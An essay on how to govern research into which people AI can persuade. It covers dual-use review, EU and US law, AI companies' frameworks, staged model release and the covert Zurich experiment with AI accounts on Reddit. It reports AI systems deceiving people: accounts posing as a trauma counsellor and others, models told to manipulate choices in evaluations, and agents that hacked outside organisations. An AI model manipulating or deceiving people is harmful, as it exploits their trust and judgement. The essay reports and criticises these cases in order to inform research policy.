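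Behavioural researchers can anticipate the hazard with little effort. A team that plans to study who pays a fraudulent chatbot can decide in advance who will see the individual records and ask participants for consent on those terms. Once the team has promised open data to a journal or funder, it is much less free to restrict access.

To judge who gains, Lewis and colleagues consider how many bad actors there are and how skilled they are. When there are many unskilled attackers, as in fraud, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it themselves. So "anyone could have worked this out" is a weak defence for publishing a finding about fraud victims.

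They also advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. That argument depends on how bad the worst case is. They judge that the worst case for mousepox, the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, would threaten civilisation, while the worst case for toxin H would be a new weapon of terror. For toxin H, they think the balance may favour at least limited disclosure. The worst plausible result of a finding about persuadable people is more fraud or more effective propaganda, which is serious but leaves time to respond. A reviewer who applied the caution appropriate to smallpox would suppress far too much.

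### Lists of dangerous subjects

For years, the US government used lists to decide which biology research needed special oversight. Under a 2014 policy that Lewis and colleagues describe, an experiment needed review only if it was one of seven specified types and used a listed organism. They point out that work outside these lists could easily produce hazardous information too.

*When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay by Sam Weiss Evans in *Issues in Science and Technology*, takes this criticism further. Evans describes a company whose researchers built AI models to predict whether possible drugs were toxic. They had never considered misuse until a security conference invited them to speak about it. They then set the models to look for more toxicity instead of less, and in under six hours had about 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal. No list of pathogens would have flagged this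 work, because the danger came from what someone could do with an ordinary tool.

A model of persuadability is just as easy to repurpose. The telemonitoring researchers ranked patients by how much a health programme would help them, and an insurer or a fraudster could use the same method to rank people by how much money contacting them would bring in.

Evans argues that lists direct attention to research that officials already know about, so new dangers are most likely to arise where nobody is looking. Evans proposes that researchers, funders and governments treat all research as dual use and consider security throughout a project, and that reviewers include social scientists and people from outside universities. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute already has social scientists, lawyers, ethicists and security experts review proposals alongside biologists.

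A label that applies to all research doesn't help a busy reviewer decide which paper to examine first. Evans accepts that lists remain essential for known threats. For persuadability, a short list of warning signs would probably work better than either approach alone. A study deserves a closer look than a survey of attitudes if it records who paid money, contains data on individuals, or bases its predictions on traits that strangers can buy data about.

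### What US policy now requires

In 2024, the US government tried to replace its older rules with a single policy on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens that could cause pandemics. The policy never took effect as planned. It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but an executive order issued the day before required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported in September that the office had missed the deadline.

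The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. It also bans funding for life sciences research that involves countries or organisations of concern. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it eight days later, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

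Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project might fall under the first ban. If it might, their institution has to assess the risks and benefits, and an independent national body then reviews the proposal. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review groups, and a breach can cost them federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

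The policy is presented as a shift from lists to a risk-based approach, which in one respect answers Evans's objection. It also includes information hazards among the possible serious consequences. But the gain-of-function rules apply only to research with a biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin. One of the seven banned outcomes is making a human population more susceptible, which in this policy means susceptible to infection.

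The US government suggests that journal editors consider reviewing papers on potentially dangerous work more strictly than usual, and it asks authors to describe their precautions only if the journal wants them to. So even in biology, researchers and editors still largely decide whether to publish.

### What ethics boards may consider

The rules for research with human participants were designed to protect those participants. In the United States, they are known as the Common Rule. Under section 46.111(a)(2), an ethics board must check that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under the same section, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks.

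If an American university wanted to repeat Talk2AI with a chatbot that asks for money, its ethics board would ask whether participants knew what they were agreeing to, whether the requests might distress them, and how the researchers would protect the records. A leak that exposed participants to fraudsters would count as a risk because it would harm people in the study. But the board should not consider whether the published result would help someone defraud other people with the same traits.

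The restriction exists for a good reason. The rule gives effects on public policy as an example of long-range effects, and a board allowed to weigh those could block research because its members disliked the likely conclusions. Ethics boards also know more about consent procedures than about criminal markets, so letting them weigh long-range effects would not guarantee good decisions.

Much research on persuadability never goes before an institutional review board. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, though many universities apply it more widely. It generally doesn't cover a company that studies its own users with its own money. It also usually doesn't cover a researcher who downloads a public dataset that someone else has de-identified, even to build a model that ranks people by how easily they change their minds.

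### Reviews that look beyond the participants

Stanford University built a process to review risks that its ethics board could not. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe it in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). Researchers applying for certain AI grants had to describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel from several disciplines commented, and researchers received the money only after completing the process. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their project's design.

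This kind of review comes early enough to follow Lewis and colleagues' first recommendation. It could lead a team to leave addresses out of its data collection or plan to restrict access to the data. But it is enforced through the grant, so it doesn't cover projects that need no grant money, and an AI agent searching an existing dataset costs very little.

Germany has a broader system. In 2015, its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, set up a Joint Committee on the handling of security-relevant research. The committee covers every discipline and encourages universities and institutes to create local ethics committees that researchers can consult. It is most concerned with research that third parties could directly misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence.

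Fraud is a harm to property, so a dataset of people who had paid fraudsters would easily fit this description. A general statement about trust in AI probably would not, since nobody can misuse it directly. The local committees mainly advise, and the researcher usually remains responsible for the decision. Advice may be enough for a psychologist with a worrying result, because it provides a second opinion before the result is public.

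#### Journals and conferences

Two kinds of journal policy might apply. Under policies on dual-use research, journals ask authors to flag work that someone could misuse, but these policies concentrate on biological and similar threats. Policies on harm to groups cover people who took no part in the research. In August 2022, *Nature Human Behaviour* published guidance under which editors may ask for changes to a paper, or reject it, if the likely harm to a group outweighs the benefit of publishing. Critics objected that editors could use the guidance to suppress unwelcome results.

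The guidance on groups mostly concerns stigma and discrimination, and a paper can avoid both while still helping a fraudster. The sentence "old people are gullible" is insulting but almost useless for targeting. A respectful paper that gives a simple, accurate score for predicting which pensioners will answer a prize letter is much more dangerous. An editor who applied only a policy on dignity could correct the insulting sentence but approve the paper with the score.

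Machine-learning researchers often publish at conferences instead. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks authors in its checklist to discuss possible harms to society and to describe safeguards if they release data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "no" if they explain why. The safeguards question is useful for Talk2AI-style datasets because it separates the decision to publish a paper from the decision to release its data.

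### The EU ban on exploiting vulnerability

The rules on targeting people are stricter than the rules on studying them. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a few AI practices outright, two of which concern influence.

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) protects everyone, whatever their traits, by banning subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a significantly harmful one.

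Because an effect is enough, a company can break either ban without planning to exploit anyone. If a chatbot that learned from users' ratings began to encourage its most susceptible users to gamble, the company could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had told the chatbot to do so. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot materially changed what those people did, which requires the same kind of comparison as any other claim about persuasion. For Article 5(1)(b), the regulator would also have to decide whether a gambling addiction counts as a disability.

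According to the European Commission, research, development and prototyping before a system's release fall outside the Act, so a university can study who is persuadable without breaking Article 5. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, add that Article 5's bans should not affect lawful medical treatment or common and legitimate commercial practices such as ordinary advertising, so a shop may still recommend products based on customers' interests.

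#### Enforcement so far

The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, says that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because there was little experience of applying it. Lawmakers have since added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is the same for Article 5's older bans.

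According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office enforces the bans when the same company provides both the AI system and the general-purpose model underneath it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems, such as an online casino's own model for ranking customers.

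That division could leave the casino's customers waiting. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had a national contact point on the Commission's list, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). People can use an online complaint tool to report systems that the AI Office supervises.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. This first big case doesn't concern persuasion, and nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will read words such as "exploit" and "significant harm" in one that does.

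### Political advertising

The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to target online political adverts only if the campaign or platform collected the data from the person concerned, and that person explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, ethnic origin or health. It also bans targeting anyone known to be at least a year below voting age.

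These conditions would make it hard to use a finding about persuadable voters. A campaign could not buy a list of trusting people from a data broker, because the broker didn't collect the data from those people for this purpose. A score that predicts whose political opinions will change probably uses information about those opinions, so the ban on sensitive profiling would apply even if people consented.

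The main exception lets parties and similar organisations use data from their own members, former members and subscribers when writing to those people. The targeting rules apply only to online advertising, so a party that used a persuadability score to decide which doors to knock on would have to follow data protection law but not these rules.

The regulation had its clearest effect before it fully applied, when Google and Meta announced that they would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, citing legal uncertainty and requirements they considered unworkable. Their withdrawal removed two of the most convenient tools for microtargeting, for honest and dishonest campaigns alike. Organisations that hide who they are, like the sponsors of the 2016 adverts that discouraged voting, are the least likely to ask for consent.

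### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data, and the UK has kept a very similar law. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to collect or use information about a person. It must not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Sensitive data need explicit consent or another specific justification. People can also object to direct marketing, including the profiling behind it, and the company has to stop.

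Whether the GDPR applies to a finding depends on the finding's form. The statement that trusting people are easier to persuade contains no personal data, so the GDPR does not restrict it. A persuadability score for a named customer is personal data, even if a model produced it and the customer never disclosed anything similar. A dataset without names can also be personal data if someone could reasonably identify people from the remaining details. A team that wants to publish participants' ages, household sizes, education and weekly answers should first test whether those details could identify anyone.

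Scientific researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose if they use safeguards, such as removing names where possible. This exception covers the research but not later targeting, so a marketing department can't rely on it merely because a scientist built the model.

A British case shows how the law can apply to choosing whom to target. Easylife, a catalogue retailer, used customers' purchases to guess their medical conditions. If someone bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, the company assumed they might have arthritis, then phoned to sell them joint patches. In October 2022, the UK's Information Commissioner fined Easylife £1.35 million for profiling 145,400 people without their consent. After the company appealed, the two sides agreed to reduce the fine to £250,000, less than £2 for each customer profiled.

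Easylife broke the law because a guess about someone's health is a guess about sensitive data. If it had phoned people whose purchases suggested that they were agreeable, the case would have been much harder to bring. The traits that researchers associate with persuadability mostly lack this special protection:

| Trait | Named in the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability | Sensitive data under the GDPR |
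| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Dementia | Yes, as a disability | Yes |
| Extreme poverty | Yes, as an economic situation | No |
| Loneliness | No, according to the Commission's guidelines | Usually not |
| Political opinions | No | Yes |
| Trust in AI | No | No |
| Agreeableness or need for cognition | No | No |

The lists are based on people's need for protection, but machine learning picks out any trait that predicts a response, even a favourite colour, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A company that exploits trusting people may still break the ban on manipulative techniques, and it needs a legal basis for using personal data whatever the trait. But a regulator would have to prove more than if the company had singled out people with dementia.

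Criminals don't ask for consent, so these laws have more effect on the businesses that sell them data. In the Epsilon case, US prosecutors used ordinary conspiracy and fraud law, so they had to prove what the employees knew about their clients. Under the GDPR, a supplier can be liable for selling personal data without a legal basis even if it believes the buyer is honest.

### AI companies' own frameworks

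The largest AI companies have written frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. Persuasion's place in these frameworks has varied.

OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

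OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

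Even a large fraud scheme can fall far below that threshold. The client who bought nearly 100 lists from Epsilon's employees took $23.7 million. It would take more than 4,000 schemes of that size to cause $100 billion in damage, and OpenAI's definition requires hundreds of billions. A framework with this threshold can reasonably leave out fraud, but that doesn't mean the harm is small.

Critics objected to the change. Zvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even among the subjects OpenAI had marked for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

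OpenAI then returned to the subject because of regulation. The EU's rules for the most advanced models require their providers to address harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with this and other laws and lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The document sets graded levels of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. The 2025 framework also remains in force, and OpenAI applied it to a new model in August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

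Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. This is a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explain that the addition builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result.

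| | OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI's 2026 framework | Google DeepMind's 2026 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Left out | Included, "exploratory" | Included, "exploratory" |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from a single incident | "Severe scale", without a figure |
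| Main response | Handled under other policies | Monitoring after release | Tests before release, and a written safety case if a model reaches the threshold |

The companies disagree less than the table suggests. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of protection against theft for a manipulative model as for one that helps with cyberattacks. It argues against costlier security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself, which is close to OpenAI's case for society-wide solutions. The practical difference is that Google DeepMind commits to first measuring a model's ability to manipulate.

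Its tests have involved more than 10,000 people in the UK, the US and India. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes them as nine studies in which models were told to manipulate participants' choices on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, and the models were least successful on health. A company that tested only one subject could therefore miss a problem in another.

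Neither company's framework includes a rule that a release committee could apply to a finding about persuadable people. Both frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, but such a finding is knowledge about users, which a company can gain from a model far below any threshold. Average test results can also hide harm to a small susceptible group, so a company that wanted its framework to cover such harm would also have to report results for the most affected users.

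Google DeepMind has already had to decide what to release. It published all the materials needed to repeat its studies so that others can measure manipulation too. An outside tester can use them to check whether a new model is dangerous, but a dishonest seller could also use them to find out which model manipulates customers best.

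## Choosing what to publish and who gets access

With so few rules on publication, a research team or company usually has to decide for itself what to release. It can split the decision, because the paper, the trained model and the records behind them don't have to go to the same people or come out on the same day. The options run from the most open to the least:

| Option | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
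| Publish everything | Anyone can check and reuse the work | Nobody can take back a copy |
| Publish the finding but not the scoring model | Charities learn what to ask, and fraudsters get no ready-made ranking | Others can't test how well the model works |
| Report groups but not individuals | No participant's record can leak from the paper | Others can't test a different explanation |
| Give structured access | Outsiders can check the work, and the holder can refuse or cut off a user | Vetting takes time, and small charities may give up on the paperwork |
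| Tell defenders first | They can act before anyone else learns of the weakness | It helps only if they can do something |
| Withhold | Fraudsters get nothing, unless there is a leak | Nobody finds the errors |
| Do not run the study | There is no data to leak | Protectors learn nothing, and someone else may run it |

Withholding the scoring model helps only if the training data also stays private, since a skilled user could rebuild the model from that data. Group results can also expose individuals. If a sample contains only one retired man with a doctorate, a table of results by age, sex and education reveals his answers. Researchers usually prevent this by not reporting results for groups below a minimum size.

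Software security researchers often tell defenders first, giving a company a fixed period to repair a flaw before they publish it. This approach suits learned targeting, because the operator of a chatbot that encourages gamblers can retrain it. The deadline matters because a company that profits from the behaviour might otherwise never change it. A head start helps less when the finding is about a trait, which nobody can patch, though a bank could use the time to write a better warning.

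Only the researchers, their funder and their ethics board can decide not to run a study, and they have to decide before any data exist. They should not run it if it would require defrauding real people, or if nobody can say how the findings would protect anyone.

### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI took a middle course with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI released four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest:

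- February: 124 million parameters, or weights
- May: 355 million, along with sample text from all four versions so that others could learn to detect it
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion

Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the model under legal agreements or through a secure interface. One of them, Cornell University, examined how susceptible people are to disinformation written by language models. OpenAI also watched online forums where people might plan to misuse GPT-2. It found some talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but almost no sign that anyone was acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring could easily have missed governments and sophisticated criminals.

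It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Perhaps GPT-2 was never very useful to bad actors. But a short calculation shows when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose that publishing a dataset would bring benefits worth 10, in any unit, but has a 10% chance of causing harm worth 200. Publishing it at once is then worth, on average,

10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10

while never publishing is worth 0. If a trial with a few vetted users costs 1 and reliably reveals whether the data are dangerous, running the trial and publishing only if the data prove safe is worth

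0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

A trial using data on persuadable people can answer specific questions. A vetted team could try to identify participants, or measure how much targeting increases persuasion among new people. Either would be more informative than watching forums for signs of misuse.

The restrictions also have to hold until the trial is over. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the model itself later. The model leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

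#### Advice for researchers and editors

After GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and nonprofits, published general advice in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It asks authors to discuss what their work makes possible beyond earlier work, and asks research managers to consider possible harms early and commend people who point them out. It also advises journals to have a separate group of experts review the risks, because the reviewers who judge a paper's quality may know little about misuse. If a paper is sound but risky, the journal can remove some details, release the work in stages or give the code only to vetted people.

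Partnership on AI also warns editors against relying only on the risks that authors disclose, since authors would soon learn to disclose fewer. It lists signs that research needs extra scrutiny, such as making an activity vastly more scalable or concerning vulnerable communities. Many papers on persuadability would show at least one of these signs, so reviewers still need a way to tell which papers are dangerous.

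### Scoring a finding

A reviewer can score a finding from 0 to 2 on each of four questions:

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How specific is it? | It describes a broad group | It helps rank people whose details the user already has | It contains records that someone could link to named people |
| Does it carry over to other settings? | One setting, or the evidence conflicts | Several subjects or groups | New people, in the setting where misuse is likely |
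| What does it add? | Misusers already know it or have something better | It saves them work | They could not get it otherwise |
| How much does it protect? | Nobody could act on it | It helps people check claims or plan protection | Defenders could use it now |

The total is the sum of the scores for specificity, carrying over and addition, minus the score for protection. A total of 1 or less suggests publishing, 2 to 4 suggests structured access, and 5 or 6 suggests withholding.

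If the scorers disagree and the release would be permanent, the holder should start with the more cautious option. The holder can easily open up a restricted dataset later but cannot recall a public one.

These cut-offs are arbitrary, and the total can mislead. For example, a finding that gives misusers no added help is usually safe to publish even if it applies in every setting, as long as it doesn't expose the participants. The scores are mainly meant to make people justify each judgement separately. At least two people, one of them from outside the team, should score the finding before they discuss it.

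### A statement, a model and a dataset

The table applies these scores to a general statement, a scoring model and three parts of the Talk2AI files:

| Object | Specific | Carries over | Adds | Protects | Total | Suggested release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "People who trust AI report changing their minds more" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Publish |
| A model that predicts who will pay a fraudster | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Structured access |
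| Talk2AI trait scores and ratings, with ages in bands | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Publish |
| Talk2AI conversations in full | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Structured access |
| Talk2AI dates of birth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Withhold |

The statement about trust scores 0 for carrying over because the evidence conflicts. Researchers can publish it safely, but they should word it carefully because nobody can take back a headline once people have read it. "Report changing their minds" is accurate, but "are easy to manipulate" goes well beyond the evidence.

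Suppose several banks pool their fraud cases to train a model on customers' ages, donations and purchases, and the model also works at a bank that took no part. The holder could keep the model on its own computers and let approved banks send in customers' details and receive scores. It could then see who was using the model and cut off anyone who misused it. It should also limit the number of requests, because someone with unlimited answers could train a copy. A model trained on Talk2AI would be much less dangerous, because anyone using it on strangers would need their trust scores.

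#### The Talk2AI files

Carrillo and colleagues followed several good practices. The University of Trento's ethics committee approved the study. Participants gave informed consent when they registered, acknowledged that they would be talking to an AI, and could withdraw at any time. The researchers say they anonymised all personal identifiers before processing the data. They suggest using the files to forecast persuasion, but also for ordinary scientific purposes such as detecting fallacies, comparing how different models affect trust, and grouping participants by how they argue.

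The files contain random codes in place of names, but the same code links a participant's four conversations to their personality answers and registration details, including date of birth and any trouble paying bills. The two sample records in the data paper show the day, month and year of birth. Carrillo and colleagues don't mention altering the dates. If they altered them, the risk of identifying participants is much lower.

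People aged 18 to 69 have about 19,000 possible dates of birth, so about 96% of the 770 participants would have one that nobody else in the study shares. A colleague or relative who knew that someone had taken part could probably find that person's record and see what they wrote and whether they had struggled with bills. A stranger would find it harder to identify a participant, because Italy has roughly 39 million people in this age range, or about 1,000 for each combination of gender and date of birth. Household size, education and job would shorten that list, as could anything participants said about themselves in the chats.

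This risk would be easy to reduce. If dates of birth were replaced with five-year age bands, other researchers could still check whether the link between trust and persuasion holds up, because exact birthdays aren't necessary for that. The full conversations, which the researchers have also published in six other languages, could move to structured access. They are useful for studying how people argue, but most statistical checks can be done without them.

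These changes would not retrieve existing copies, so a participant who withdraws consent now still couldn't make strangers delete those copies. The researchers' description of the consent procedure doesn't mention public release of the chats, although the consent form may have.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The dispute over the accounts centered on consent.

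*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes three versions of the experiment. In the first, the comments were generic. In the second, they drew on a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which a language model had guessed from the user's past posts. In the third, they came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies, used a language model to pick the best, and posted it after a random delay.

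The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on Reddit and received 137 deltas (awards for changing a user's view), or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers reportedly found in their draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones (PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*). The accounts posed as, among others, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

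#### The ethics review and the complaint

The university's ethics committee saw a proposal in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers did not follow it, according to Retraction Watch's follow-up to *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

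The team originally planned to use arguments based on values. Critics, including the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit (*We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*), say the team later began to use personal traits without another ethics review. The researchers replied that they had used only broad traits.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the moderators, the university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher but could not prevent publication. It also argued that "suppressing publication is not proportionate" to the importance of the results, because the risks to users were minimal.

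The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university then said that the researchers had decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the researchers also apologised and took the draft offline. The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began.

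#### Whether the experiment was justified

The researchers argued that people on the forum ask for opposing arguments, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. They also thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum's members would stop trusting that they were arguing with people.

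Other researchers have studied similar questions with participants' consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part without knowing whether they would talk to a person or an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a riskier study, in which a model argued for conspiracy theories. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information might be inaccurate. Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory received corrections before leaving.

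The Zurich researchers could fairly reply that people who know they are in a study behave differently from people on a forum, but that doesn't explain why they didn't ask the moderators first. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand. The moderators might well have refused this experiment, in which case the team should not have run it there.

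#### Whether to publish the results

The decision about publication is harder, because withholding the results could not undo the experiment. The Decoder reports that the moderators feared publication would encourage more such studies. But covert AI accounts are a real threat, and platforms need to know how well they work.

The best reason not to publish was the lack of consent, since the results would have given a manipulator very little. The comments were already on Reddit, and the draft had described the method. A better compromise might have been for an independent group to analyse the data and publish the results without crediting the original team. That would have reduced the reward for breaking the rules and still let others check the work. But it would have used data about people who had never agreed to take part, so the moderators might reasonably have objected to that too.

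### When secrecy and openness backfire

The researchers withdrew their draft, but the press had already reported its claim about the AI's persuasiveness, and outsiders can't test that claim properly. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them. They used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. But the archive doesn't show which comments drew on a user's inferred traits, so nobody can tell from it whether using those traits made the AI more persuasive.

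Outsiders also can't tell how many of the users who replied were themselves bots, or how long such accounts would normally last. Reddit says it had identified most of them before anyone told it about the experiment (Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

Secrecy can also attract the people it is meant to keep out. Lewis and colleagues note that American worries about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own biological weapons programme. On a much smaller scale, Solaiman and colleagues attribute online talk about misusing GPT-2 to media coverage of its first release. A team that publishes dates of birth in a dataset, then deletes them and explains why, tells everyone which file to look for, whereas quietly leaving them out from the start attracts no attention. A paper's discussion of possible misuse can also draw attention to what it warns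 about. Partnership on AI suggests that reviewers could see the full discussion and readers a shortened one.

#### One team publishes what others withhold

Withholding a result achieves little if another team publishes it. In 2019, students at two universities independently rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to release his version after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could replicate GPT-2.

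The risk grows quickly with the number of teams. Suppose that ten teams have the same dangerous finding and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Teams can reduce the risk by consulting each other and taking the others' doubts seriously, but they first have to know who else has the finding. OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2, because researchers tend to keep unpublished work private. If ten teams can find a pattern in public data, a fraudster with an AI agent may find it too, which weakens the case for withholding it.

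#### Stricter rules for universities than for companies

After the Reddit experiment, the Zurich ethics committee said it would review studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments on their platforms. Nothing similar happened to companies that experiment on their own users. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2025) condemned the experiment but said companies were probably running many more unethical ones with even less oversight. It added that companies have cited earlier scandals to justify restricting outside research while continuing their own experiments on users.

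Academic oversight also has large gaps. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that relatively few researchers who use Reddit data seek ethics committee approval. But tightening the rules only for universities could push research on persuadability into companies, which can keep the results private and use them to sell things.

A company may say it is withholding a finding to protect the public, but Partnership on AI points out that outsiders find it hard to tell whether the company is instead protecting a valuable secret. One solution is to let independent researchers inspect the work without publishing the dangerous parts. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering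 results. The same arrangement could work for a company's data on persuadable users, provided the company couldn't veto the board's choices.

#### Labelling a group as gullible

Even a finding that fraudsters can't exploit can harm the people it describes. Suppose that older people are, on average, more persuadable than younger people by a fifth of a standard deviation. If persuadability follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a randomly chosen older person is more persuadable than a randomly chosen younger one only about 56% of the time. A bank that questioned every pensioner's payments because of this finding would insult many careful people. Being labelled persuadable might also make fraud victims more ashamed to report what happened.

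Careful wording doesn't always prevent a paper from causing distress. Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University and colleagues retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after complaints, and Lyons apologised for the distress it had caused the community they studied.

Researchers can reduce stigma by reporting how much groups overlap in how persuadable they are, and by naming a circumstance instead of a group where the evidence supports it. If bereavement explains why some older people are easier to persuade, "people who have recently lost a partner" is fairer than "the elderly". The more specific description would also help a charity know when to offer support, and a fraudster know when to approach.
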